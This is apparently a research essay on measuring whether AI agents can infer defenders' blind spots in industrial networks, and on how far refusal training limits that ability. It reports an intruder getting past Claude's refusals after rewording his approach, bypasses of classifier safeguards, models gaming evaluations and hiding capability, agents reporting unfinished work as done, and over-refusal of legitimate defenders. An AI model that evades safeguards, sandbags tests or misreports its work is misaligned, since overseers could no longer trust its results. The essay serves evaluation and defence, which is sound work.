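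A noisy agent has the most to gain from knowing which parts of a network nobody is monitoring. On a network with an active security team, an agent that recognised a forgotten gateway could work there undisturbed, while one that chose its route only by technical weakness would soon set off an alarm that somebody answered. Adding defenders to the test ranges would therefore make them harder and also make knowledge inference useful to the agent, which it is not on an undefended network. AISI wrote in April that it planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response, and in May that it was developing them.

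Booz Allen (2026) reports that a coordinated set of active defence measures, including deception, cut AI attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The report does not describe those tests. The company announced the report on 2 September 2026 together with Guile, a new product for countering autonomous attackers that is similar to the measures tested. The figure may be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell which models it applies to or how intensive their attacks were.

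If deception does work this well, it could mislead agents that try to infer what defenders do not understand. Defenders can deliberately make a decoy look neglected, and an agent that took every sign of neglect at face value would be fooled. To judge what the defenders really understood, it would have to consider that they had put the decoy there on purpose. Success against good decoys would therefore be better evidence of this ability than success on a network where every machine that looks neglected really is.

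AISI has also tried models on a system that people use. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used leading models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations, which are settings that leave a system exposed. The engineers wanted to improve their defences and told the models what kind of problem to look for. The platform runs in the cloud and controls no machinery.

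Even so, this exercise, unlike the others, involved a platform whose owners can say whether a bad setting that a model finds was a blind spot or a weakness they already knew about. Finding a blind spot would still count only as weakness inference unless the model had also judged, from something on the platform, that the engineers did not know about it.

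## How inference about a defender's knowledge can be measured

To score a model on knowledge inference, a tester has to know how the defenders' network is set up and what the defenders believe about it. AISI's engineers could have supplied both for their own cloud platform.

A hospital auditor could be right that the backup generator won't start but wrong that nobody knows it. Anyone can check the first claim by trying to start the generator, but checking the second means asking the staff. Giving her a single mark for finding the fault would hide her mistake about what the staff know.

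The measurement should show how closely the model's estimate of the defenders' beliefs matches their actual beliefs. For example, a utility's staff may think a contractor removed an old link to the plant when the link still works. A model that reports only the working link has described the system correctly but has not shown that it knows the staff think the link is gone.

Testers will find it harder to establish what defenders believe than to establish facts about their equipment. Two colleagues may believe different things, so the tester has to decide whose belief counts. Asking about a belief can also change it, because an engineer who is asked who looks after a gateway may go and find out.

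### Games in which players misunderstand the game

Hypergames, which date back to work by Bennett in 1977, are game-theoretic models built around differences in what each side believes and knows. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) notes that classical models leave out these differences, which matter especially in cybersecurity. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of players and, for each player, the game as that player perceives it. Each perceived game specifies who is playing, what each player can do and which outcomes each prefers, and a player can be wrong about any of these.

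The running example is rock-paper-scissors with a player who does not realise that scissors is allowed. In the game she sees, paper never loses, so she has good reason to keep playing it. An opponent who assumes she knows all three moves will choose at random and beat her in about a third of the rounds. If he works out what she is missing, he can play scissors and win every time. He knew the full rules in both cases, so the increase in his win rate comes entirely from working out which move she does not know about.

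Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2018), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, use a notation that makes the distinction exact. They write p(A, G) for player A's perception of a game G, and p(AB, G) for A's perception of B's perception of it. With A as the attacker, D as the defender and G, loosely, as the real situation at a utility, the terms line up as follows:

| Notation | Meaning | What to compare it with |
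|---|---|---|
| p(A, G) | the attacker's picture of the utility | G, to score asset recognition and weakness inference |
| p(D, G) | the defender's picture of the utility | G, to find blind spots |
| p(AD, G) | the attacker's picture of the defender's picture | p(D, G), to score knowledge inference |

The players in a hypergame see different games. The hypergame is first-level if none of them realises this and second-level if at least one does. If staff have forgotten a gateway and an intruder who finds it assumes that they know about it, the hypergame is first-level. It becomes second-level once he realises that they have forgotten it.

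The theory also distinguishes two kinds of mistaken perception. Trencsenyi and colleagues call a perception underperceived if it omits something real and overperceived if it includes something that doesn't exist. A forgotten gateway is an example of the first, and a lapsed maintenance contract that everyone thinks is still running is an example of the second. A model might be good at detecting only one of the two.

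Misperceptions can also last. Bakker and colleagues describe hypergames that stay stable because each player does what the others expect, so nobody has a reason to revise their beliefs. For example, two departments could each assume for years that the other is looking after a gateway. A model would learn little about this misunderstanding from their ordinary behaviour, so it would need other evidence, such as conflicting documents.

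Most security research on hypergames has the opposite purpose, which is to help defenders deceive attackers. In *Deceptive Labeling* (2020), for example, the defender knows that the attacker has mistaken a decoy for a real machine. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) presents a model by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues that contains the real game and two games derived from it, one for each side. *Playing Along* (2026) trains a language model to follow an attacker's beliefs and steer those beliefs away from the information it protects. The mathematics would work equally well with the roles reversed, but it only specifies which estimates to compare. A tester still has to get a usable estimate from the model and find out what the staff actually know.

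### Whether language models track beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others theory of mind. The standard test is a false-belief task. Alice puts a ball in a box and Bob leaves the room. Alice then moves the ball to a basket. A child who understands that Bob missed the move predicts that Bob will look in the box.

Early tests gave mixed evidence that language models can infer what people know. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski had an assistant write forty new tasks so that models could not have memorised the answers, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman changed a task about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" by making the bag transparent. The person in the story could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often failed to account for this. Both models are now very old. *Belief-reality separation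 lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues have since tested 41 open-weight models and found that larger ones respond more to what a story implies about people's knowledge.

Newer tests require more than a single answer about Bob. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, a Google study, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had 14 models play a matching game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one example, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are bicycle, scalpel, fabric and stitches. If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the tailor should pick "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring. If neither knows, the researchers expect "bicycle", the only word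 unconnected to either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most of the other models did so in 20–30% of games. When neither knew, nearly all the models failed without a hint in the prompt to think about the other player's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With the hint, most succeeded in 10–30% of games. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time.

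This test comes closest of the belief tests to measuring whether a model can reason about ignorance, but it used only ten scenarios. It also had no human players for comparison, so it is unclear how many people would settle on "bicycle". Most of the models were small, and Google has since released Gemini 4. The prompt also told each player who knew what, whereas an intruder's model would have to infer this, a different and probably harder task.

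*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating facts from beliefs. It asked models to read 895 short stories and list what happened and what each character believed. The models recovered events more reliably than beliefs. In a second task, the models were given the beliefs and asked to label them, and they correctly identified whether information was private, shared or public only 56–75% of the time. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowledge of an event that the character had missed. A cyber evaluation that scores only the final result could miss the same kind of error.

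Models can score low on such tests because they lose track of the facts in a story, not only because they reason poorly about minds. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a program keep track of where everything was and who had seen or heard what. GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88% on a benchmark of household stories (humans score 82.5%) and from 42% to 89% on one involving several people (humans score 93.5%). Keeping track of these facts had been much of the difficulty, but 27 of the 40 remaining errors that the researchers examined were failures to reason correctly from an accurate record.

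Booz Allen's ranking understated what Claude Sonnet could do with an attack harness. An intruder could give a model similar software to track which team received which document, so a test without such software might understate what the model could infer.

High scores are also ambiguous, because they may not reflect reasoning specific to beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside two open-weight models and found components that detect when any representation differs from reality, whether it is a belief or a photograph taken before something moved. They leave open whether the models also do something specific to beliefs.

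A model could detect that an old network diagram omits a gateway without modeling what anyone at the utility believes. The engineers may know that the diagram is wrong and keep the correct version on a whiteboard. Detecting that a document is outdated can help a model infer what the engineers know, but a model that does only this has not inferred anything about them.

### What published cyber evaluations capture

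None of the published cyber evaluations discussed here isolates knowledge inference, but several measure something close to it or have features that such a test would need.

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole attack chain, the stages from studying a target to achieving the goal. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, looking for the stages where attackers get stuck and AI might save them the most time or expertise. They then built 50 new challenges around those stages. In each, the model has to find a flag, a random string hidden in the target system. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, solved 12 of the 50.

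Some of the challenges come in pairs that differ in what the model is told about the defences. When Gemini had to search a large set of files without triggering a monitoring system, it succeeded in 50% of attempts if the testers told it how the system worked and in 5% if they didn't. On a similar task that involved encrypting files, the rates were 44% and 10%. With a fuller security product, the rate was 10% either way, perhaps because the task was too hard for the model even with the information.

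These pairs show how much a fact about the defences can help an attacker. However, the testers gave Gemini the fact, so it did not have to infer it, and the fact was about software rather than anyone's beliefs. A model given a full description of an alarm might still be unable to infer whether anyone responds to it.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, built *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark with scenarios based on real incidents. Its simulated networks have monitoring that reacts to the attacker, and its simulated employees vary in how alert they are to manipulation. The benchmark scores models on single tasks, sequences of steps and whole campaigns. It records wrong turns, dead ends and poor recovery from mistakes, as well as success.

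Irregular describes employees who differ in how easily an attacker can fool them, but it doesn't say whether they differ in how well they understand their own network. It also lists no measure of what the model infers about their knowledge. A model that adapts its approach to a trusting employee has presumably inferred something about that person, but a model might also succeed without any such inference by trying everyone in turn.

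Expert grading could measure inference about a defender's knowledge, but experts have so far graded other capabilities. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, scenario writers use written criteria to rate how difficult each step would be for a human, and colleagues review the ratings before any model is tested. The ratings cover six capabilities, including reconnaissance, social engineering and operational security. Operational security includes understanding defensive measures, but none of the six is about understanding what the defenders know.

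A modest need for knowledge inference would also barely change the combined score. The formula takes the natural logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the hardest capability dominates. If a step needs one capability at difficulty 7 and another at difficulty 3, the combined score is ln(e⁷ + e³ − 1), or about 7.02. A reader who saw only that total could not tell that the step required the second capability. Irregular recommends reporting the scores for each step and capability separately, which helps only if knowledge inference has its own column.

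Evaluators can use question-and-answer tests to ask a model directly what somebody knows, which they rarely do in attack simulations. These tests also cost little to run. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it is hard to write questions that resemble real attacks but that models cannot answer from memory. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, add that many tests use questions no attacker would ask, or lack reliable answers to check against. None of their own 100 realistic questions covered moving between machines inside a network, the stage at which an intruder would cross from IT to OT.

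In an earlier uplift trial, RAND researchers gave participants up to eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and found no statistically significant gain from the models' help. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND later gave the challenges from that trial to an AI agent, Claude Code, which solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Within a year, the chatbot trial had therefore become a poor guide to what agents could do.

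Such trials are the best way to find out whether a model's inferences help anyone, but they don't show which inference helped. RAND's challenges also used targets that nobody was defending. Sperisen and colleagues now recommend tests with active defenders. These would be more realistic but much more expensive, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were.

Some research infers the thinking of human attackers rather than defenders. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) used language models to look through notes that attackers kept during exercises for signs of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. A defender who understood such tendencies could choose deceptions that exploit them. Hans et al. (2025), in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, reconstructed attackers' behaviour from network logs and, separately,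 from the attackers' own notes. The two reconstructions agreed well for activity visible on the network.

Neither study measures how well an attacker understands a defender, but the comparison with notes is a useful precedent because it checks an inference from technical traces against what the people involved wrote at the time. Staff at utilities also write things down, so a similar comparison could be made there.

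### What three successes in ten attempts can show

An overall success rate combines several abilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find that many AI companies' thresholds depend only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. They propose splitting the risk into linked probabilities that evaluators can estimate separately and update. Even a two-part version is informative:

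chance of completing the attack = chance of reaching the OT part × chance of success once there

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT section of Cooling Tower and did not reach the OT part. The result therefore doesn't measure its skill at industrial controls, because a model that always fails at them would have got the same result as one that always succeeds.

The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts. Its success rate on the OT part can't be calculated without knowing how many attempts reached that part. It would be 30% if all ten did and 100% if only three did.

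Inferring what a defender knows is a further step that depends on earlier ones, because an agent cannot compare two maintenance plans that it never opens. An agent that misses a blind spot may have reasoned badly or not found the evidence. Testers can distinguish these explanations by starting some runs at a later stage and giving the agent the evidence. However, the agent then lacks whatever else it would have learned in the earlier stages.

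Chance matters as well. A model that succeeds three times in ten might have a true success rate well above or below 30%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range from a small number of attempts. For a success rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the centre is 0.356 and the half-width is 0.248, so the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The model could therefore be anything from an unreliable tool to one that usually succeeds by the second try.

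The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable in small samples. For ten failures in ten attempts, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. The Wilson interval gives 0% to 28%. More attempts narrow the Wilson interval only slowly, and 30 successes in 100 would still give 22% to 40%.

If only three of the ten attempts reached the OT part and all three succeeded there, the Wilson interval for success at that stage is 44% to 100%. If all ten reached it and three succeeded, the interval is 11% to 60%. Knowing only that three attempts succeeded therefore rules out very little about the model's skill with industrial controls.

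These intervals are also valid only if the attempts are independent. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target, so testers have to reset the system between attempts. The intervals account only for chance variation, not for how the result would change with a different prompt, a bigger computing budget or better supporting software.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

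General knowledge is the most serious confound, because the generic guess that the office team doesn't understand the plant is often right. A model could easily learn this guess in training, since Bakker and colleagues wrote about a knowledge gap between security specialists and control engineers as early as 2018.

Bawatneh and colleagues found that a high score can be misleading when one answer is very common. In one of their labelling tasks, the correct answer was "neutral" in nearly 92% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87% on that task, which is worse than always answering "neutral".

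Balanced accuracy reduces the advantage a model gets from always giving the more common answer, because it averages the model's scores for each type of case. Suppose eight of ten organisations have a certain blind spot and two don't. A model that always claims to find it is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, the same as tossing a coin. This correction is possible only if the test includes organisations whose staff understand their systems well. If every organisation in the test had the blind spot, the same model would score 100%.

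Hints in the prompt are harder to avoid. If a tester asks what the defenders have overlooked, the model can already infer from the question that they have overlooked something. In the matching game, many models failed almost completely without a sentence about considering the other player's knowledge, and had some success with it. Testers can use such a prompt to find out what a model can do, but they need a neutral one to find out what it does without a hint. The neutral prompt is closer to the Monterrey case, where the operator asked only for a survey of the network.

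A model that guesses whether staff know something has a good chance of being right. Lucky guesses are less of a problem when the model has to find a flag, because nobody can guess a long random string. Listing many candidates makes it more likely that at least one is right. Suppose staff have one blind spot, and a model names 20 systems that include it. The model has found 100% of the blind spots, but only 5% of its claims are correct. F1, which Bawatneh and colleagues use to score models' lists of beliefs, combines these two figures and would give this model about 10%.

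A model's explanation is weak evidence that it reasoned correctly. It might pick a gateway because the name looks industrial but, when a tester asks why, answer that the office team has probably forgotten it. Rocca and colleagues found many cases in which a model's written reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly but its choice did not match that reasoning.

Using another model to grade the explanations adds uncertainty. When Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 as the judge of whether models had extracted the right beliefs, scores rose by 14 to 19 percentage points. GPT-5 had agreed with human graders 88% of the time, and Llama 3.3 76%. Most models stayed in the same order, so a judge like this may be good enough for ranking models but not for deciding whether one has crossed a threshold.

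A better check is to change the evidence and see whether the judgment changes. Ullman did this by making the bag transparent. If a model is given a current maintenance contract for a machine and still answers that nobody maintains it, its earlier answer probably didn't depend on the paperwork, whatever reasons it gave. Records of what an agent read before making its judgment would also help, since it can't have relied on a document it opened later.

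A further weakness of simulated organisations is that a test designer has to plant the blind spot, so a model may find it by inferring what the designer would hide rather than what the defender does not understand. Testing on real organisations avoids this problem but exposes their actual blind spots to the testers.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), states that this has become more common and that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model might therefore score low on knowledge inference because it held back, or high because it exploited a loophole.

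### The risk of publishing test materials

Developers usually keep cyber tests private so that models don't learn the answers in training. Google DeepMind wrote new challenges for this reason instead of relying on public ones, and Irregular keeps its scenarios private. Leaks would do more damage to tests of knowledge inference than to other cyber tests, because realistic material is scarce and one leaked set of documents could spoil a large share of what testers have.

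The test material could also help attackers directly. A convincing test would need many records of the kind a utility keeps, and an answer key that identifies what the staff misunderstood and which records revealed it. Anyone with this material could train a model to look for the same signs elsewhere. If the records came from a real utility, the answer key would also show what that utility's staff misunderstood, and removing the name might not be enough to hide which city's water system it was.

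A drawback of keeping a test private is that outsiders cannot tell whether it has any of the confounds above. For example, a developer could report that its model scored 80% on knowledge inference when a generic guess would have scored just as well.

Irregular has published the scoring method for SOLVE+ and invited criticism, but it keeps the scenarios private. A developer that tested knowledge inference could likewise publish the score that a generic guess would earn, the number of attempts, how often graders agreed, and how much the results changed with the prompt, since these figures would not help an intruder find a gateway. A government institute such as AISI could inspect the scenarios if it could keep them secure.

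## What refusal training does and does not prevent

If a test showed that a model was good at knowledge inference, its developer would probably respond first with refusal training, which teaches a model to decline requests that the developer considers harmful. Refusal might stop an intrusion before the model judges what the defenders understand, but it may not remove the model's ability to make such judgments. For example, a model that declines to break into a water utility might still answer a polite question about which of the utility's machines nobody looks after.

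### How a model learns to refuse

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for refusal training. The developer writes a detailed policy on what the model may help with. People and other models then produce examples based on the policy, and the developer trains the model on them until it refuses harmful requests by itself. The model must generalise from these examples to new requests.

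A model that has learned to refuse to write a program for breaking into a bank will probably also refuse to write one for breaking into a hospital. It is less clear what the model will do when someone gives it a list of the hospital's servers and asks which ones matter most, since a new IT manager or an intruder might ask that.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) investigated what models learn to recognise by examining which requests for help three models from 2024 refused. The 2,390 requests came from students who were defending live systems in an American competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, and that these accounted for one refusal in eight.

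The researchers therefore looked at meaning as well. They turned each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and trained a program to predict refusals from it. Given one refused and one accepted request, the program identified the refused one about 83% of the time. A program given only whether a request contained offensive terms or a claim of authorisation managed 57%, little better than chance. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refused requests that were close in meaning to harmful material. They leave open exactly what the models treated as harmful, and newer models may refuse different requests.

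If refusal depends on this kind of resemblance, it will work better against some parts of an intrusion than others. A model would be more likely to refuse a request for malware, which closely resembles the harmful examples, than a request to compare two maintenance plans, which resembles ordinary office work but could reveal a blind spot in the defenders' knowledge.

### Other places to intervene

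Developers also use safeguards that act on the training material, the conversation or the customer:

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Effect on the ability itself |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removes documents on dangerous subjects before training | May keep the model from acquiring it |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to decline some requests | Leaves it largely in place |
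| Separate classifiers | Uses other AI systems to detect misuse and block answers | Leaves it in place |
| Account monitoring | Looks for misuse in customers' activity and bans accounts | Leaves it in place |
| Restricted access | Limits a model, or a less guarded version, to approved users | Leaves it in place |

Filtering training data is the only one of these safeguards that aims to keep the model ignorant, but it is poorly suited to preventing knowledge inference. A developer can leave out papers on making a nerve agent without making the model much worse at anything else. But a model finds a blind spot by noticing that ordinary documents disagree, a skill that accountants, lawyers and editors also want it to have. Leaving out manuals for industrial gateways might make it harder for the model to recognize these assets, but a model with internet access could look the manuals up, as Claude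 did in Monterrey.

### What remains when a model refuses

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers passed cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic tested Fable on attack tasks with the classifiers set to block answers instead, it made no progress, although nobody in that test was trying to evade them. Anthropic described Mythos, which had no such cyber safeguards, as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. Because the two share a model, the difference in performance came from the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the November versions also share a model.

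Similarly, OpenAI explains in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to make it much more capable than GPT-5.5. If a developer can remove refusals without adding much skill, the model must already have had most of the skill while it was refusing.

Both examples concern hacking, and neither company has published a comparison of knowledge inference with and without safeguards. Still, refusal training seems even less likely to remove the ability to make these inferences than to remove hacking skill, because developers want their models to read and compare documents well.

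Passing a request to an older model keeps customers from using skills that only the newest models have, but a commercial model could already recognise an industrial gateway by January 2026. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, so it would not necessarily help an intruder. If it did help, passing the request to an older model would have offered little protection.

### Refusals and bans in the Mexican campaign

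Claude recognised the Mexican operator's first requests as suspicious. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the operator presented the work as a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. But the operator also told Claude to delete records of what it did, and Claude objected that a legitimate tester would document their actions instead of hiding them. This reasoning was good, but it depended on the operator asking for something an honest tester would not want.

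The operator changed approach and Claude began to help. According to SOCRadar's summary of Gambit's report, roughly 40 minutes passed between the refusal and live commands. Anthropic told reporters that Claude still refused some demands after the campaign had begun. These refusals evidently did not stop the campaign. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) counts 34 sessions over about seven weeks.

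OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with Gambit's. In February, OpenAI said it had identified the operator's attempts to use its models in ways that broke its policies, and that its tools had refused. Gambit said in the same news story that the operator had used ChatGPT to learn how to move through networks, which credentials to use and how likely the victims were to notice. GPT-4.1 wrote the thousands of reports on stolen server data that Gambit described in April.

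Read literally, OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts it identified, so both accounts could be true. OpenAI's tools may have refused requests that looked like attacks, while GPT-4.1 accepted thousands of requests to organise data about servers, a task many IT departments might also request. OpenAI may also have known less in February than Gambit published in April. But unless Gambit was wrong about which model wrote the reports, OpenAI's models gave the operator some help.

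The distinction matters because those reports identified which machines the operator should attack next. Ranking targets is closer to asset recognition and weakness inference than writing attack software is, and it was apparently the part that OpenAI's safeguards did not stop.

Both companies banned the accounts involved. Anthropic did so after investigating Gambit's claims, so its ban probably came too late for the agencies the operator had already stolen from, though it may have prevented further attacks. Unit 42 discusses the campaign alongside activity from June 2026 and notes that reports on both describe attackers using several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1. If the same people were responsible, they were using commercial models again within four months of the bans.

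### Remarks that nobody requested

In Monterrey, Claude picked out the gateway although the operator had only asked for a survey. The request didn't mention industrial targets, so a rule against helping people find them would not have led Claude to refuse it when it arrived.

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, suggest judging a cyber request by five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for the same thing. Surveying a network is only a small part of an attack, and IT departments often need to do it. A policy based on these properties would therefore probably allow many requests for network surveys, regardless of what the surveys later revealed.

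A developer could instead check the model's answers, but a line identifying a gateway would look the same in an attacker's survey as in an auditor's report. If the model left out every industrial system, its surveys would mislead honest users, and a utility that relied on one might overlook its own gateway. A model could more easily refuse the next step. Claude went on to try to log in to the gateway, and login attempts are much easier to recognise as part of an attack than a remark about a server's importance. Refusing at that point would have prevented the attempts, but Claude's operator would already have known where the gateway was.

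It would have been better for Claude to refuse before surveying the network, because the operator had broken into it. A chatbot has no chance to refuse at that stage if the intruder does the survey by hand, as this operator probably could have done, and then asks it to explain the results.

Remarks about what staff don't understand would be even harder to catch. For example, "The two departments disagree about who maintains this server" contains no technical instruction, and any competent manager would want to know about the disagreement.

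### Claims of authorisation

The same work can be a crime or a paid service, depending on whether the network's owner has agreed to it. A model in an ordinary conversation cannot establish whether the owner has agreed, because it receives only text. An intruder can claim to have permission as easily as a consultant can. A signed contract pasted into the conversation is also only text, and the model usually cannot contact the owner to check it.

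Whether a model refuses a request can depend on what the user says about their purpose. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, introduced differently. All three models refused one request and carried out the other. The researchers conclude that a policy should depend on the technical content of a request, because intruders will lie about their intentions.

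Campbell and colleagues found that models also refuse honest users, and do so more often when those users mention their authorisation. Students who mentioned it, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. Perhaps the models had learned that people who volunteer such assurances are often lying. When the researchers removed the claims, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because they rephrased requests that the models had already refused, and a model that refuses inconsistently will accept some of them on a second try. The rate was 50% for requests that contained both a claim of authorisation and offensive terms, but the published figures imply that there were only about ten.

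Training a model to believe such claims will make it help more intruders, and training it to distrust them will make it turn away more defenders. A model that reasons better can detect some lies, as Claude did when it noticed the instruction to delete records, but it can't detect a lie that is consistent with everything else in the conversation.

### The case for refusing anyway

A refusal delays an intruder. In one seven-week campaign the delay was only forty minutes, but that operator kept trying and succeeded. Others may have given up, and they would not appear in a report on stolen data. Public cases therefore probably understate how much refusal prevents, by an unknown amount.

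Anthropic's stated goal for Fable 5 was to make any remaining ways around its safeguards slow and costly enough that the company could detect them before anyone used them at scale. On this view, a refusal is useful even if the user later gets past it, because each attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's single harmful cyber requests, with or without any of 30 publicly known evasion techniques. However, testers have got past such safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers did so with GPT-5.5.

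A model that refuses to take part in an intrusion also avoids giving dangerous help later on, including help that its developer didn't anticipate and no rule mentions. If Claude had declined to work in the utility's network at all, it would never have seen the gateway. This is the strongest argument that refusal training deals with knowledge inference. It holds for an agent that carries out the intrusion itself, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that receives a few harmless-looking documents from someone who stole them without its help.

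### Counting safeguard failures

Claims that a safeguard failed are often based on automatic scoring, which can exaggerate the harm. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), small AI models made 225 attempts to get harmful help from each of two targets, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. A model from the other company judged each target's answers. The judge rated Claude as compromised in 40% of attempts, but a researcher who read those answers found no harmful content that someone could act on. Many were refusals laid out in the format the attacker had requested. Human review lowered GPT-4o's rate less, from 60.9% to 45.8%.

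The 0% figure for Claude is less certain than it looks because one researcher read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. The study also used automated graders with a published scoring guide, and the two that scored every answer rated 4.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful. However, the guide gives credit for partial help, which the researcher did not count. All the methods indicate that Claude resisted much better than GPT-4o and that the original 40% figure was far too high.

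The correction could cause a different error in tests of knowledge inference. The researcher counted an answer as harmful only if it gave concrete steps someone could carry out. By that standard, a remark that nobody seems to maintain a particular gateway would count as harmless, although it might help an intruder more than a page of code.

In June 2026, the American government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. It argued that the bypass added little to what people could already do, because the flaws were simple and other public models could find them without any bypass. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June after its own researchers tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong. A new classifier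 blocks the bypass technique in more than 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique and does not show how well the classifier handles others.

Riegler and colleagues see the episode as a dispute about measurement, because no shared scale existed for rating a bypass. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, based on how much capability the bypass adds, how widely that capability applies, how easily someone could turn the bypass into an attack and how easily others could discover it. A bypass scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result with similar effort. Evaluators could apply the same comparison to an inference by asking whether the intruder could have learned about the neglected gateway from a model that needed no bypass.

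### What defenders lose

Defenders ask many of the same questions as intruders, so a model that refuses those questions can leave defenders without answers during an attack. The models that Campbell and colleagues studied refused 12.2% of requests from students, all of whom were legitimate defenders. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off weaknesses before someone exploits them), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about reading logs. The study counted vague answers as refusals, so some students whose requests were counted as refused got partial help.

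When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it or do the task by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated defender might do neither, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished. They did not test this, but the risk is a reason for utilities to check what a security agent actually did.

If models refused to analyze industrial systems, defenders would lose analysis that could find blind spots before an intruder does. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* describes a model producing a first pass at an industrial investigation in ten minutes, a job that the company's chief executive estimated would take his best analyst 120 hours. The comparison overstates the time saved, because an expert still had to check the model's work. At one mine, a model also found systems that the operators did not know were there.

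At the mine, a model found a real blind spot, but Insane Cyber does not report that the model worked out that the operators did not know about the systems. The operators could have told the company so afterwards, in which case the model only recognized the systems. The company sells industrial monitoring and based the article on a conversation with an Anthropic executive, so both sides had reasons to present the technology well. The article also describes mistakes. For example, a model given data from a mine's power equipment may confidently conclude that it is looking at an electricity substation and base the rest of its analysis on that error.

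Developers have tried to reduce unnecessary blocking. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the earlier cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary. Fable still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and the reduction does not show how many of the remaining blocks affect defenders.

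### Vetting users

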